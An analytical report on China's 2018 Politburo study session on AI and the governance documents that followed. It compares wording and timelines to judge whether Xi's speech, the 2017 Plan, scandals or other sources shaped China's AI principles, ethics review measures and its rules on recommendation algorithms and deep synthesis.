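# The Chinese Politburo's 2018 study session on AI and the governance documents that followed

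## What the Politburo was told in October 2018, and what was already policy

The Politburo is the body of about 25 officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. On 31 October 2018 it held its first study session on artificial intelligence (AI). Xi Jinping, the party's leader, told the members that China must develop the technology faster and that it needed laws and ethical rules to keep AI under control. Over the next five years Chinese authorities published a set of AI governance principles in 2019, a code of ethics in 2021, and then binding rules on recommendation algorithms, AI-generated or AI-altered media, and generative AI services.

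Nearly everything Xi asked for on governance in October 2018 was already government policy, and much of it had been published in almost the same words. The governance documents that followed look like a response to his speech when read in order, and in part they may be.

### How a study session works

At a study session, Politburo members hear an expert lecture on one subject and discuss it, and the General Secretary gives a speech. The state news agency Xinhua then publishes an official summary, or readout.

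Politburo study sessions are only partly for learning. The English version of the 2018 readout is *Translation* (2018) from DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy. The translation's editor cites other uses of the sessions that the scholar Yiyi Lu listed in 2007. Leaders use them to signal to lower officials, build consensus among themselves, advance policies and improve their own image. Most of these uses make sense only if the leadership has already largely settled on a policy. So a session can matter without producing any new ideas, if ministries learn from it that an existing idea now has Xi's attention.

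Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave the lecture in October 2018. He already sat on the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee, which the government had formed to help carry out its 2017 national AI plan.

### The readout, in order

Xinhua's summary opens with Xi's description of AI as a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that other industries follow it. Xi said that AI's development affects whether China can seize the opportunities of a new technological revolution.

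Xi next turned to core technologies. He wanted more basic research, scientists willing to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier, and key technologies firmly under Chinese control. He also wanted China to use its large stock of data and huge market, and to train more specialists. He described an economy moving from fast growth to "high-quality" growth and wanted AI in every sector, from farming to services. On livelihoods, he called for AI in schools, medicine, housing, transport, and care for elderly and disabled people. In public administration, he asked for AI systems to support government services and decisions, better pooling of government data, smart cities, and deep use of AI in public security.

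Only after all this did Xi turn to risk. The governance part of the readout consists of two sentences near the end, about 75 words in an English text of roughly 1,200. One more sentence follows them, telling officials at every level to study the technology. Pulled apart, the two sentences contain these requests:

- analyse and prevent the potential risks of AI development;
- protect the interests of the people and national security;
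- ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable";
- bring several disciplines together to study the legal, ethical and social issues;
- build and improve the laws, institutions and ethical principles that AI's "healthy development" needs.

At least in Xinhua's version, Xi did not name a particular risk here, set a deadline, give any ministry the job, or single out a kind of AI system for control.

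The official English coverage did not mention these requests. *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (Cao, 2018), published the next morning in the state-run newspaper China Daily, covered growth, core technologies and talent but not risk, law or ethics. This suggests which parts of the session the newspaper's editors considered news, but it is weak evidence about Xi's own priorities because, as DigiChina points out, official media often give less detail in English.

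### The plan of 2017

Fifteen months earlier the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan). The Chinese original is *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), and the standard English version is DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The 2017 Plan is mostly an industrial strategy. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

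The State Council set a governance target for each of its three dates. By 2020, China was to have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas. By 2025, it was to have a first system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms, along with the ability to assess and control AI's security. By 2030, that system was to be more complete. Officials who wrote AI ethics principles in 2019 or drafted binding rules in 2021 were therefore working to a timetable set before the 2018 session.

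The stock phrase 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable), which Xi used in 2018, also appears in the opening part of the 2017 Plan. There the State Council warned that AI might change employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy and strain international norms, and called for prevention and guidance to ensure that AI's development met all three conditions.

The first of the three, 安全, can mean either "safe" or "secure". DigiChina's translators chose "safe, reliable, and controllable" in 2017, though a few pages later they wrote of "secure and controllable" applications. They translated the phrase in the 2018 readout as "secure, reliable, and controllable". The Chinese term is the same in both documents, but someone comparing only the English texts could infer a shift from preventing accidents to guarding the state. The context did change slightly, since the State Council put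 the phrase after a list of social harms and the readout puts it directly after national security.

Xi's second governance sentence has an even closer precedent in part five of the 2017 Plan, which begins with a call to strengthen research on AI's legal, ethical and social issues, and to establish laws, regulations and an ethical framework that safeguard its healthy development. Xi's version adds the pooling of disciplines and includes "systems and institutions" among the things to build, but otherwise the two match almost clause for clause. In the heading above the 2017 passage, the State Council presented these laws and norms as a means of promoting AI development.

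The speech follows the 2017 Plan closely. This is easiest to see in their lists of AI's new characteristics, which have nothing to do with governance.

| Chinese term in the 2017 Plan | DigiChina's English, 2017 Plan | DigiChina's English, 2018 readout |
|---|---|---|
| 深度学习 | deep learning | deep learning |
| 跨界融合 | cross-domain integration | interdisciplinary convergence |
| 人机协同 | man-machine collaboration | human-machine cooperation |
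| 群智开放 | opening of swarm intelligence | group intelligence development |
| 自主操控 | autonomous control | autonomous operation |

Both lists have the same items in the same order, and the differences in English come from the translators. Before the list, both texts name the same five driving forces in the same order: mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks and brain science. The State Council also named the demands of the economy and society as a driving force, but the readout omits them.

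Other parts of the speech also appear in the 2017 Plan, including the hope for "transformative and disruptive" breakthroughs in theories, methods, tools and systems, the AI systems for government decisions, and the forecasting of public needs. The "lead goose" phrase and the line about high-quality growth are new in 2018. The State Council had still written of an economy in a "new normal" in 2017. Whoever drafted Xi's speech most likely had the 2017 Plan at hand. The drafting records are closed, and both texts may draw on an earlier internal paper, but either way the governance lines were not new instructions.

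On governance, the 2017 Plan is also far more specific than Xinhua's readout of the Politburo session, and would have been more useful to regulators writing rules for algorithms in 2021. The State Council wanted research on civil and criminal liability for AI, on privacy and property, and on a system for tracing faults and holding people to account. It gave priority to safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, and asked for a code of conduct for developers. It outlined two layers of supervision, one holding designers accountable and the other overseeing use, so that regulators could follow an AI system from algorithm design to application. It also called for tougher penalties for companies that abused data or invaded privacy.

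The industry ministry had also issued an action plan for 2018 to 2020 before the Politburo session, in December 2017, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) shows.

### A lecture to the legislature five days earlier

In the same week as the Politburo session, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most of China's laws. Tan, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave the lecture on 26 October 2018, according to CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL*, a note from an Indian research centre.

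Much of the lecture covered the history of AI and China's gap with the United States, but near the end Tan turned to law. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, said that China had to ensure AI's "secure, controllable, and reliable development" before it could benefit from the technology. Chinese lawmaking and risk management, Tan thought, lagged behind the technology and might become a major constraint on innovation. Tan proposed research on legislation, an open and transparent system of supervision, and systematic study of AI's effects on national security, jobs, ethics and privacy. Tan also cited two foreign models, White House consultations and the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 principles that researchers had signed voluntarily.

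Tan used the same three adjectives as the stock phrase, in a different order, and could not have taken them from the Politburo session, which had not yet happened. The latest remark by Xi that Tan cited, a letter of 17 September to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, dealt with public services and city management. Tan also cited the 2017 Plan repeatedly. The lecture shows that scientists were pressing the legislature for AI laws without Xi's speech to prompt them. Two lectures to two leading bodies within a week may also point to a coordinated push from above, but neither text settles this.

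### What the readout cannot show

The readout, a summary the party approved for publication, does not include the text of Gao's lecture. Xinhua devoted one sentence to the lecture, reporting that Gao explained the subject and offered opinions and suggestions, and one to the members' discussion. The public record does not show whether Gao warned the Politburo about a particular danger or whether any member objected to regulation.

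Xi's speech may also have contained more. The party sometimes publishes fuller versions of such speeches later. Its journal Qiushi published Xi's speech to an October 2024 study session on culture about six months later, in five numbered sections. It is unclear whether a fuller version of the 2018 speech on AI was ever published.

Gao returned to the subject in the party newspaper People's Daily on 24 February 2025, in an article on Xi's statements about AI that a university's party propaganda department (党委宣传部, 2025) reprinted in a study guide. Gao opened with the "lead goose" line and another sentence found in the 2018 readout, but did not mention having lectured at that session. The article's six recommendations cover, in order, core technology, a national computing network, open-source development, applications, international exchange and ethical governance. The order resembles that of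 the readout. Under ethical governance, Gao named data security, algorithmic discrimination, privacy and intellectual property as risks to assess. The article is a poor guide to what the Politburo heard in 2018, because Gao wrote it more than six years later, after the arrival of large language models, and in a genre meant to expound the leader's words.

### How to judge influence

The Politburo did not hold another study session on AI until April 2025, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The 2018 session is therefore the only one on AI that the documents of 2019 to 2023 could have drawn on.

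In February 2019, less than four months after the session, a new expert committee on AI governance was set up. The preface to the committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2024 reprint) records that the office in charge of carrying out the 2017 Plan founded it. The date fits both a push from the Politburo and the 2020 deadline, so timing alone does not show which explanation is right.

- Does the later document share wording with the readout that has no earlier source? "Safe, reliable and controllable" fails this test, and so does the call for legal, ethical and social research. Little distinctive governance language remains once these are gone.
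- Do the drafters cite the session, either in the document or in the official explanation of it? A citation is better evidence than a common phrase. Still, Chinese officials routinely invoke Xi for policies that began elsewhere, so it may show only whose authority they wanted. Silence proves little in the other direction, because a speech can move a project up a ministry's list without leaving a word in the final text.
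- Where do the actual requirements come from? The two sentences of October 2018 contain nothing specific enough for a company to obey or break. When a rule obliges a company to do something definite, the detail has to come from another source, whether the 2017 Plan, an existing law, a ministry, a scholar's proposal, a company's own practice or a public scandal.

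## The expert committee's principles and ethical norms

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) put Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, in charge of the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the Expert Committee). Yang's *Ethical A.I. in China*, a set of lecture slides, dates the appointment to 15 February 2019. Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* reports that the office that carries out the 2017 Plan held its annual work conference on the same day. MOST probably announced the committee there. Xue said the committee was founded in March, perhaps because its members first met on 26 March.

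China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles* reports that MOST gave the committee three tasks: to promote AI's healthy development, to strengthen research on its legal, ethical and social issues, and to promote global governance of AI. The first two repeat wording found in both the 2017 Plan and Xi's speech, so they do not show whether MOST was drawing on the Plan or the speech. But on 31 October 2019, a year to the day after the Politburo session, MOST vice-minister Li Meng listed the committee and its principles among the steps the ministry had taken to carry out the Plan, according to 环球网's Chinese news report *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019).

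The timing is also consistent with some influence from the session. MOST created the Plan's implementing office and a 27-member advisory committee in November 2017, within four months of the Plan, but created a governance body only after the Politburo had met. Xue also sat on the advisory committee with Gao Wen, who had attended the session. The Plan's 2020 deadline would explain the timing just as well.

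The Expert Committee had seven members. Five came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two were Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of the facial recognition firm Megvii. According to DigiChina, the investor Kai-Fu Lee sent written recommendations to the first meeting.

### The eight principles of June 2019

On 17 June 2019 the committee published its Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI (the 2019 Principles), with the subtitle "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence". In DigiChina's translation the eight are:

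1. Harmony and friendliness. AI should serve human well-being, on the premise of societal security and respect for human rights.
2. Fairness and justice. Developers should eliminate bias and discrimination in data collection, algorithm design and products.
3. Inclusivity and sharing. AI should promote green, coordinated, inclusive and shared development, without data or platform monopolies.
4. Respect for privacy. People have a right to know and to choose, and should be able to revoke permission to use their data.
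5. Secure/safe and controllable.
6. Shared responsibility.
7. Open collaboration, across disciplines and borders.
8. Agile governance.

The fifth principle restates the last part of the party's stock phrase as properties that an engineer could try to build. Under it, developers should keep improving a system's transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and "gradually achieve" systems that others can audit, supervise, trace and trust. They should also make systems more robust and harder to interfere with.

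*Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), co-written by Expert Committee member Huang Tiejun, explains what meeting some of these principles would require. To make a system traceable, engineers record the history of its training data, model, algorithm and decisions, so that an investigator can work backwards from an accident. To make a system explainable, researchers may build a simpler model that approximates it and is easier to read. Wu and colleagues judged that such techniques were not yet mature enough for wide commercial use, so "gradually" seems a realistic choice of word. They also found no agreement on what a fair algorithm is and noted that some of the competing definitions are incompatible, so a company told to eliminate bias would still have had to decide which kind.

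Under the principle of shared responsibility, the committee asked for an accountability mechanism that sets out the duties of developers, users and the people AI affects. It did not say how to divide blame when a system fails. The committee also said that people should be told of the possible risks and effects when AI is used on them.

Agile governance means finding and fixing risks as the technology develops, over the whole life of a product, while promoting innovation. The committee also wrote that researchers should keep studying the potential risks of more advanced future AI, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. Xinhua's summary of Xi's speech contains nothing about AI that far in the future.

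### Where the wording came from

The committee did not mention the 2017 Plan or the Politburo session in the preamble to the 2019 Principles, but the preamble's wording can be compared with both.

| 2019 preamble | 2017 Plan | 2018 readout |
|---|---|---|
| AI has entered a new stage | same phrase | no close match |
| cross-domain integration, human-machine cooperation, swarm intelligence | same items, in a list of five | same items, in a list of five |
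| AI is profoundly changing human life and the world | near-identical opening sentence | no close match |
| healthy development | same phrase | same phrase |
| coordinating development and governance | no close match | no close match |
| safe/secure, reliable and controllable | same phrase | same phrase |
| economic, social and ecological sustainability | no close match | no close match |
| community of common destiny for humanity | no close match | no close match |

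The drafters most likely worked from the State Council's 2017 Plan. Where the Plan and the readout differ, the preamble follows the Plan. The fifth principle ends with a call to form AI security assessment and control capabilities (形成人工智能安全评估和管控能力), the exact characters the State Council had used for its 2025 target. The closest match to Xi's speech is the seventh principle's call for exchange across disciplines, but such calls are too common in science policy to be strong evidence that the drafters drew on the speech.

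Other lines come from other party language. "Community of common destiny" is Xi's foreign policy slogan. Green, coordinated and shared development are three of the five "development concepts" the party adopted in 2015.

Neither Xi's two sentences on governance nor the ethics passages of the 2017 Plan cover human rights, bias in data and algorithms, or the right to know. A likely source for these is the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 28 May 2019, three weeks before the committee's principles. MOST and the Beijing city government back the academy, and universities and companies took part in the drafting, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a report by MERICS, a German research institute on China. Zeng Yi, who led the academy's research centre on AI ethics, also sat on the Expert Committee.

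Foreign models probably also mattered. Researchers at the Beijing academy had compared more than 20 sets of AI principles, and Wu and colleagues list the recurring themes as security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability, and fairness. The 2019 Principles cover all of them. MERICS found that some key tenets closely resemble the European Union's guidelines and concluded that Chinese researchers were already looking to Europe. But Zeng told the state broadcaster CGTN that while many companies were developing "human-centric" approaches, China wanted to promote harmony between humans and ecology (quoted in Liu, 2019, *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*).

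The committee clearly wanted foreign readers. Its own English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), changes the line on sustainability to support for the UN sustainable development goals. Its eighth principle also mentions engaging multiple stakeholders, which the Chinese text (2019) does not.

MERICS warns that the borrowed term "human rights" does not imply liberal democratic values here, and that "societal security" implies stability and collective well-being as the party defines them. Yin Qi's company, Megvii, helped write the principles, which oppose discrimination, but the MERICS report lists it among firms associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities.

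A year after the 2019 Principles were issued, Xue said that more AI companies had adopted internal policies based on them, but that companies still needed to collect less user data and protect it better (Dou 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). MERICS was less impressed with company codes in general and found that few firms had turned them into concrete procedures. Megvii listed the members of its ethics committee, but one of them said he had never joined.

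### The Ethical Norms of 2021

On 25 September 2021 the Expert Committee published a longer and more practical document, the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (the 2021 Ethical Norms). This time the committee named its sources in the opening sentence, which presents the norms as a way to implement the 2017 Plan and to work out the 2019 Principles in detail. That sentence does not mention the Politburo session.

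CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) gives six basic norms in English: advance human welfare, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, ensure controllability and trustworthiness, strengthen accountability, and improve the cultivation of ethics. It then lists eighteen specific norms for four kinds of activity. The headings below are condensed from Yang's slides.

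| Activity | What it covers | Specific norms |
|---|---|---|
| Management | planning, policies, regulations, standards, resources, supervision | agile governance; active practice; correct use of power; risk prevention; inclusivity and openness |
| Research and development | research, technology and product development | self-discipline; data quality; safety; avoiding bias |
| Supply | production, operation, sales | market rules; quality control; users' rights; emergency safeguards |
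| Use | purchase, consumption, operation | good use; no misuse or abuse; no malicious use; timely feedback; skill in use |

The most important addition is under controllability. In 2019 the committee had treated control mainly as a quality of the machine that better engineering could improve. In 2021 it described powers that people should hold. Humans should have full power to make their own decisions. They may accept or refuse AI services, and may at any time withdraw from an interaction with AI or stop an AI system's operation. The committee also required that AI always remain under human control.

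The accountability norm adds that humans are ultimately responsible, so a company could not blame a harmful decision on its algorithm. The committee also told everyone involved not to evade investigations into responsibility.

These are strong statements, but the basic norms do not settle whether the power to stop a system belongs to its owner, its operator or the person it affects. Unlike someone using a chatbot, who can close it, a person walking past a police facial recognition camera has no obvious way to withdraw, and MERICS describes heavy use of AI in public security.

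CSET also points out that the committee specified no means of enforcement and no punishment for violators. But the norms may have been meant to guide the people who would write later rules. The document gives this reading some support. Its stated purpose is to offer ethical guidance, and "management" explicitly includes making policies, regulations and technical standards, so the norms address officials who draft rules.

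### From guidance to compulsory review

In March 2022 two higher bodies, the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council, followed with Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics. Opinions of this kind are instructions to the whole government, and their authority comes from the bodies that issue them. Scientists and developers were to assess or review the ethical risks of their work. Projects involving people or laboratory animals needed approval from an ethics committee, and organisations that could not form one were to use another's. The two offices also wanted important ethical norms turned into law, with priority for the life sciences, medicine and AI, according to the passages Yang reproduces.

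AI was only one of their concerns. In November 2018, less than a month after the Politburo session, the scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, which caused outrage in China and abroad. That scandal is at least as plausible a reason for a national system of ethics review as Xi's remarks on AI.

In September 2023 MOST and nine other departments issued general measures that set out the basic procedures and standards for ethics review in all fields of science. The legal basis for the measures is the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and the 2022 opinions.

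The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments then wrote a version for AI, dated 20 March 2026 and published on 3 April. The measures took effect on the day of issue. They apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They also apply to any other work for which the law requires an ethics review. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) has an English translation.

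The person in charge of a project applies to the ethics committee of their own university, hospital, institute or company. If the organisation has no committee, or its committee is not able to do the review, the application goes to an outside service centre that a local authority or ministry has set up. People without an employer must also use a centre. Applicants describe their algorithms, data sources, tests and intended users, assess the risks, and submit a plan for emergencies.

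| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Time limit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | most projects | at least five committee members, with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law | 30 days | generally at least every 12 months |
| Simplified | everyday levels of risk, small changes, or routine follow-up | two or more committee members | 30 days | set by the committee |
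| Expert re-examination | projects on the government's high-risk list | the committee or centre, then a government-organised expert group | 30 more days for the experts | generally at least every 6 months |
| Emergency | public emergencies | the committee or centre | generally 72 hours, or 36 before an expert re-examination | stepped up |

The high-risk list has three entries:

- systems joining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
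- algorithms and applications able to sway public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at stake.

Reviewers can approve a project, refuse it, or send it back for changes and a second review. Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text of the measures requires another review. Reviewers can later suspend or end a project if its risks change.

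The measures also indirectly address the lack of enforcement that CSET noted in 2021. They set no fines of their own, but require authorities to investigate violations and impose penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. A committee inside the organisation proposing a project is usually still the first to review it.

The ministries cite the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures as their basis. In the industry ministry's official explanation (2026), officials also cite the party Central Committee's July 2024 call for stronger science ethics, and name algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as growing risks. They do not mention the 2018 session or the 2017 Plan, or credit the Expert Committee.

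Article 3 of the 2026 measures lists seven principles. The first five are those of the 2022 opinions, in the same order. The other two, protecting privacy and security (保护隐私安全) and ensuring controllability and trustworthiness (确保可控可信), are identical to two of the six basic norms in the Chinese text of the Expert Committee's 2021 Ethical Norms. The drafters probably took the general list and added the two norms that the Expert Committee had written for AI. This is the best evidence that the Ethical Norms guided later rules.

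The review requirements also keep some of the earlier content. Reviewers must check for logs that make data, algorithms and models traceable, which the committee had asked for in 2019. They must also check that users can control, guide and intervene in a system's basic operation. This requirement is weaker than the 2021 power to stop any system at any time, but reviewers can test it.

In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme to work out how to run the reviews, starting in provincial-level regions with national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Many companies may never face the expert re-examination, because Article 26 lets them skip it if they already register or seek approval for their systems under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, provided that regulators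 check ethics in the process. A different regulator issued those rules, which had been in force for years.

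## The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is a regulator founded in 2014 whose main task is to control online content. It signed the provisions on recommendation algorithms (the algorithm rules) on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. It signed the provisions on AI-generated or AI-altered content (the deep synthesis rules) on 25 November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. The industry and public security ministries co-signed both sets, and the market regulator co-signed the algorithm rules.

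*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is the fullest account of how these rules came about. Sheehan points out that the algorithm rules never use the term "artificial intelligence". The CAC wrote them as internet rules for services that happened to use machine learning, which somewhat weakens their connection to a Politburo session on AI.

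### What the algorithm rules require

Article 2 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (DigiChina, 2022) applies the term "algorithmic recommendation" to algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter search results or make dispatching decisions. The rules can therefore cover news feeds, search engines and food delivery apps.

| Subject | Main duties of the provider | Do the rules set their own fine? |
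|---|---|---|
| Content | uphold "mainstream value orientations"; display matching content on front pages, hot-search lists and pop-ups; generate no fake news | no |
| Manipulation | no fake accounts, likes or reshares; no rigging of topic lists or search rankings | yes |
| Design | no models that lead users to addiction or excessive spending | yes |
| Users' choices | explain the basic workings; offer a way out of personalised recommendations; let users delete the tags that describe them | yes |
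| Minors and the elderly | no steering of minors towards online addiction; help for older users against fraud | no |
| Workers | protect pay and rest; improve the algorithms that set orders, pay and hours | no |
| Prices | no unreasonable differences in price based on a consumer's habits | no |
| Competition | no use of algorithms for monopoly or unfair competition | no |

The provider must offer users either the option of recommendations that ignore their personal characteristics or a switch that turns recommendations off. If an algorithm has a major effect on a user's interests, the provider must also give that user an explanation.

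Where the rules set a fine, it is between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $1,600 to $16,000 at the time) and applies only if a company refuses to correct a problem or the case is serious. Regulators can also order the company to temporarily stop updating its content, which would hurt a large platform much more. For the duties marked "no", regulators have to rely on other laws. This matters most for the clause on workers, because it sets no minimum pay, maximum hours or delivery times that an inspector could check.

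### What the deep synthesis rules require

Deep synthesis means using deep learning and similar methods to generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Most people would now call it generative AI.

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) describes two levels of labelling. Providers must put a digital watermark in everything their systems generate or edit. If the result might confuse or mislead the public, they must also add a noticeable label. In March 2025 the CAC and three other bodies issued separate labelling measures that build on this distinction between visible labels and marks hidden in a file's data.

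Providers must check users' real identities and review both prompts and outputs, by machine or by hand. If a tool can edit people's faces, voices or other biometric features, the provider must remind users to get those people's consent. Such tools also need a security assessment, as do tools whose output might involve national security or the nation's image. Companies that supply providers with the underlying technology also have assessment and filing duties. The rules set no fines and leave punishment to existing laws.

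### How the algorithm registry works

The algorithm rules created the registry, a CAC filing system, and the deep synthesis rules extended it. A company must file there if its algorithm has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning that the algorithm could sway what people think or move them to act.

A company must file its name, the service's form, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it plans to publish within ten working days of launching a service. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to check that the filing is complete, issue a number and publish the entry. The company must display the number on its website or app, with a link to the entry, and report any change within ten working days.

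On paper, the filing process is a form of registration rather than licensing, since officials can refuse a filing only if it is incomplete. The CAC later used the process more like a licensing system for chatbots.

The public sees only a small part of each filing because the CAC keeps most of it private to protect trade secrets. The first published entries, in August 2022, gave a short, non-technical description of each algorithm. Sheehan found from the CAC's user manual that companies also had to tell the regulator whether their input data included biometric or identity information, and to list the open-source and in-house datasets used for training. Each algorithm needs its own entry, so some companies have made more than five filings for a single app.

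It is unclear how much officials could do with this information at first. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Sheehan cites, CAC officials who met staff of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, understood so little of the technical detail that the staff had to explain it with metaphors.

The idea of a registry had several possible sources, none of them in the 2018 readout. China has long kept registries of websites, books and construction projects, and the CAC had set one up for blockchain services in 2019. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for an algorithm registry in 2016, after the death of a student who had tried a bogus treatment he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the drafting, one expert also pointed the CAC to New York City's directory of algorithms, though it covers those used by city agencies, while China's registry covers those of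 companies.

### The scandals behind the clauses

The content duties go back to a dispute over the news app Toutiao, which ByteDance launched in 2012. In a December 2016 interview, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, said the app should match readers with what interested them, not teach them values, and that it did not need an editor-in-chief. The party newspaper People's Daily responded within weeks that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website published articles attacking recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, the last of which called for better regulation. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

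All of this happened before the 2018 session. Sheehan argues that the underlying problem was control of the news. Before Toutiao let an algorithm choose which stories to feature, the party could always hold a person responsible for the choice.

Deepfakes became a public issue in China in February 2019, when a user known as "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress's face with another's in a television drama clip. Two months later, legislators proposed a ban on using information technology to fabricate a person's likeness. The face-swapping app Zao came out in August 2019 and topped Apple's Chinese app store within days, which set off a wider argument about privacy. In November, the CAC issued rules on online audio and video that required labels on fabricated material. The CAC's explanation of those rules (2019) described deepfakes as a danger to political and national security.

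In early 2019 the CAC also asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The alliance's committee drafted a pledge for companies to respect users' right to choose, as well as technical requirements for news recommendation. The timing is consistent with the 2018 session having prompted the request, but by then the CAC had been disciplining Toutiao for more than a year, and the face-swap video had just come out.

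The off switch and the pricing rule come from Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which the legislature passed a week before the CAC published its draft of the algorithm rules. Article 24 required an option without personal targeting or an easy way to refuse, banned unreasonable price differences, and gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that strongly affect them. The CAC carried these points over in similar words.

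Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the CAC's August 2021 draft included protection for workers because of a magazine report and the outcry over it. The report, published in Renwu in September 2020, described food delivery riders who ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet times set by the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, which together held 98 percent of the market. It drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and spread widely. In July 2021, the State Council called on platforms to improve these algorithms, and seven agencies told them to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times.

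This is the best evidence for the origin of any clause in either set of rules, because it comes from participants rather than a comparison of texts. The clause had some effect on the companies. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that adjusting the algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan reported in its registry entry that it calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. It is much less clear whether riders' working lives improved.

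The term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent, the company that owns the messaging app WeChat. In May 2020 its research institute published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unscientific label that stigmatised a useful technology. The report proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media, and advised governments not to rush into regulation. The CAC adopted the term in its draft of January 2022. The report may also have led to broader rules than Tencent wanted, since it described many uses beyond face-swapping and the CAC's rules cover most of them, including generated text.

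### What changed before the final text

The CAC published the draft algorithm rules on its own. A later version, co-signed by the market regulator, added a clause against monopolistic behaviour. Sheehan thinks the market regulator probably asked for it.

DigiChina found that the CAC had dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". Both of the Expert Committee's documents had opposed bias, so on this point the binding rules moved away from the committee's advice.

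The CAC also added ethics review to the list of systems a company must have. A commentary it published in March 2022, available in English as CSIS's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, highlights this addition. It also cites the 2019 Principles as an example of AI ethics guidelines and argues that Article 4 of the rules absorbed some important principles from the field. This links the rules to the Expert Committee, but only loosely, because Article 4 calls for fairness, openness and good faith in a single sentence.

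### Party instructions closer than the 2018 session

On 25 January 2019, less than three months after its session on AI, the Politburo held a study session on the media. Members toured the new media operations of People's Daily, the newspaper that had led the attack on Toutiao. Xi told them to use mainstream values to steer "algorithms" and told the responsible departments to tighten their management of new media. By March 2019, a party newsletter at a Shanghai university carried the full text of the speech.

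Some of its wording reappears in the later documents.

| Xi, January 2019 | Later text |
|---|---|
| steer algorithms with "mainstream value orientation" (主流价值导向) | the same term in Article 6 of the algorithm rules |
| "using it well is the real skill" (用得好是真本事), as the third part of a slogan | the whole slogan in the September 2021 guiding opinions |
| correct political direction, opinion orientation and values (政治方向、舆论导向、价值取向) | the same trio in the guiding opinions and in Article 4 of the deep synthesis rules |

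The slogan is the strongest of these matches. In January 2019, Xi said that he had often used its first two parts, on "positive energy" (the party's term for uplifting content) and on keeping control, and that he was now adding a third. Officials who used all three parts in 2021 were therefore repeating his addition. The other two matching phrases could have come from elsewhere in party language. Even so, this is clearer evidence of influence than anything in these rules that can be traced to the October 2018 session.

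A more direct instruction came in December 2020, when the party's Central Committee issued a five-year outline on building a society based on law. Point 22, in DigiChina's *Implementation Outline for the Construction of a Rule of Law Society (2020-2025)* (2020), calls for management rules on "algorithmic recommendations, deep fakes" and other new applications. The CAC's two sets of rules cover recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A separate sentence in the outline calls for guidance on developing and using new technologies, including AI, big data and cloud computing. The Central Committee treated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as problems of online information.

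In September 2021, between the draft and the final algorithm rules, the CAC and eight other bodies, including the Central Propaganda Department and MOST, issued guiding opinions on the governance of algorithms. DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021) sets out a three-year plan that includes security assessments, a filing system and grading of algorithms by risk. The Chinese text also includes an instruction for companies to set up ethics reviews, which is the most likely source of the clause the CAC added to the final rules.

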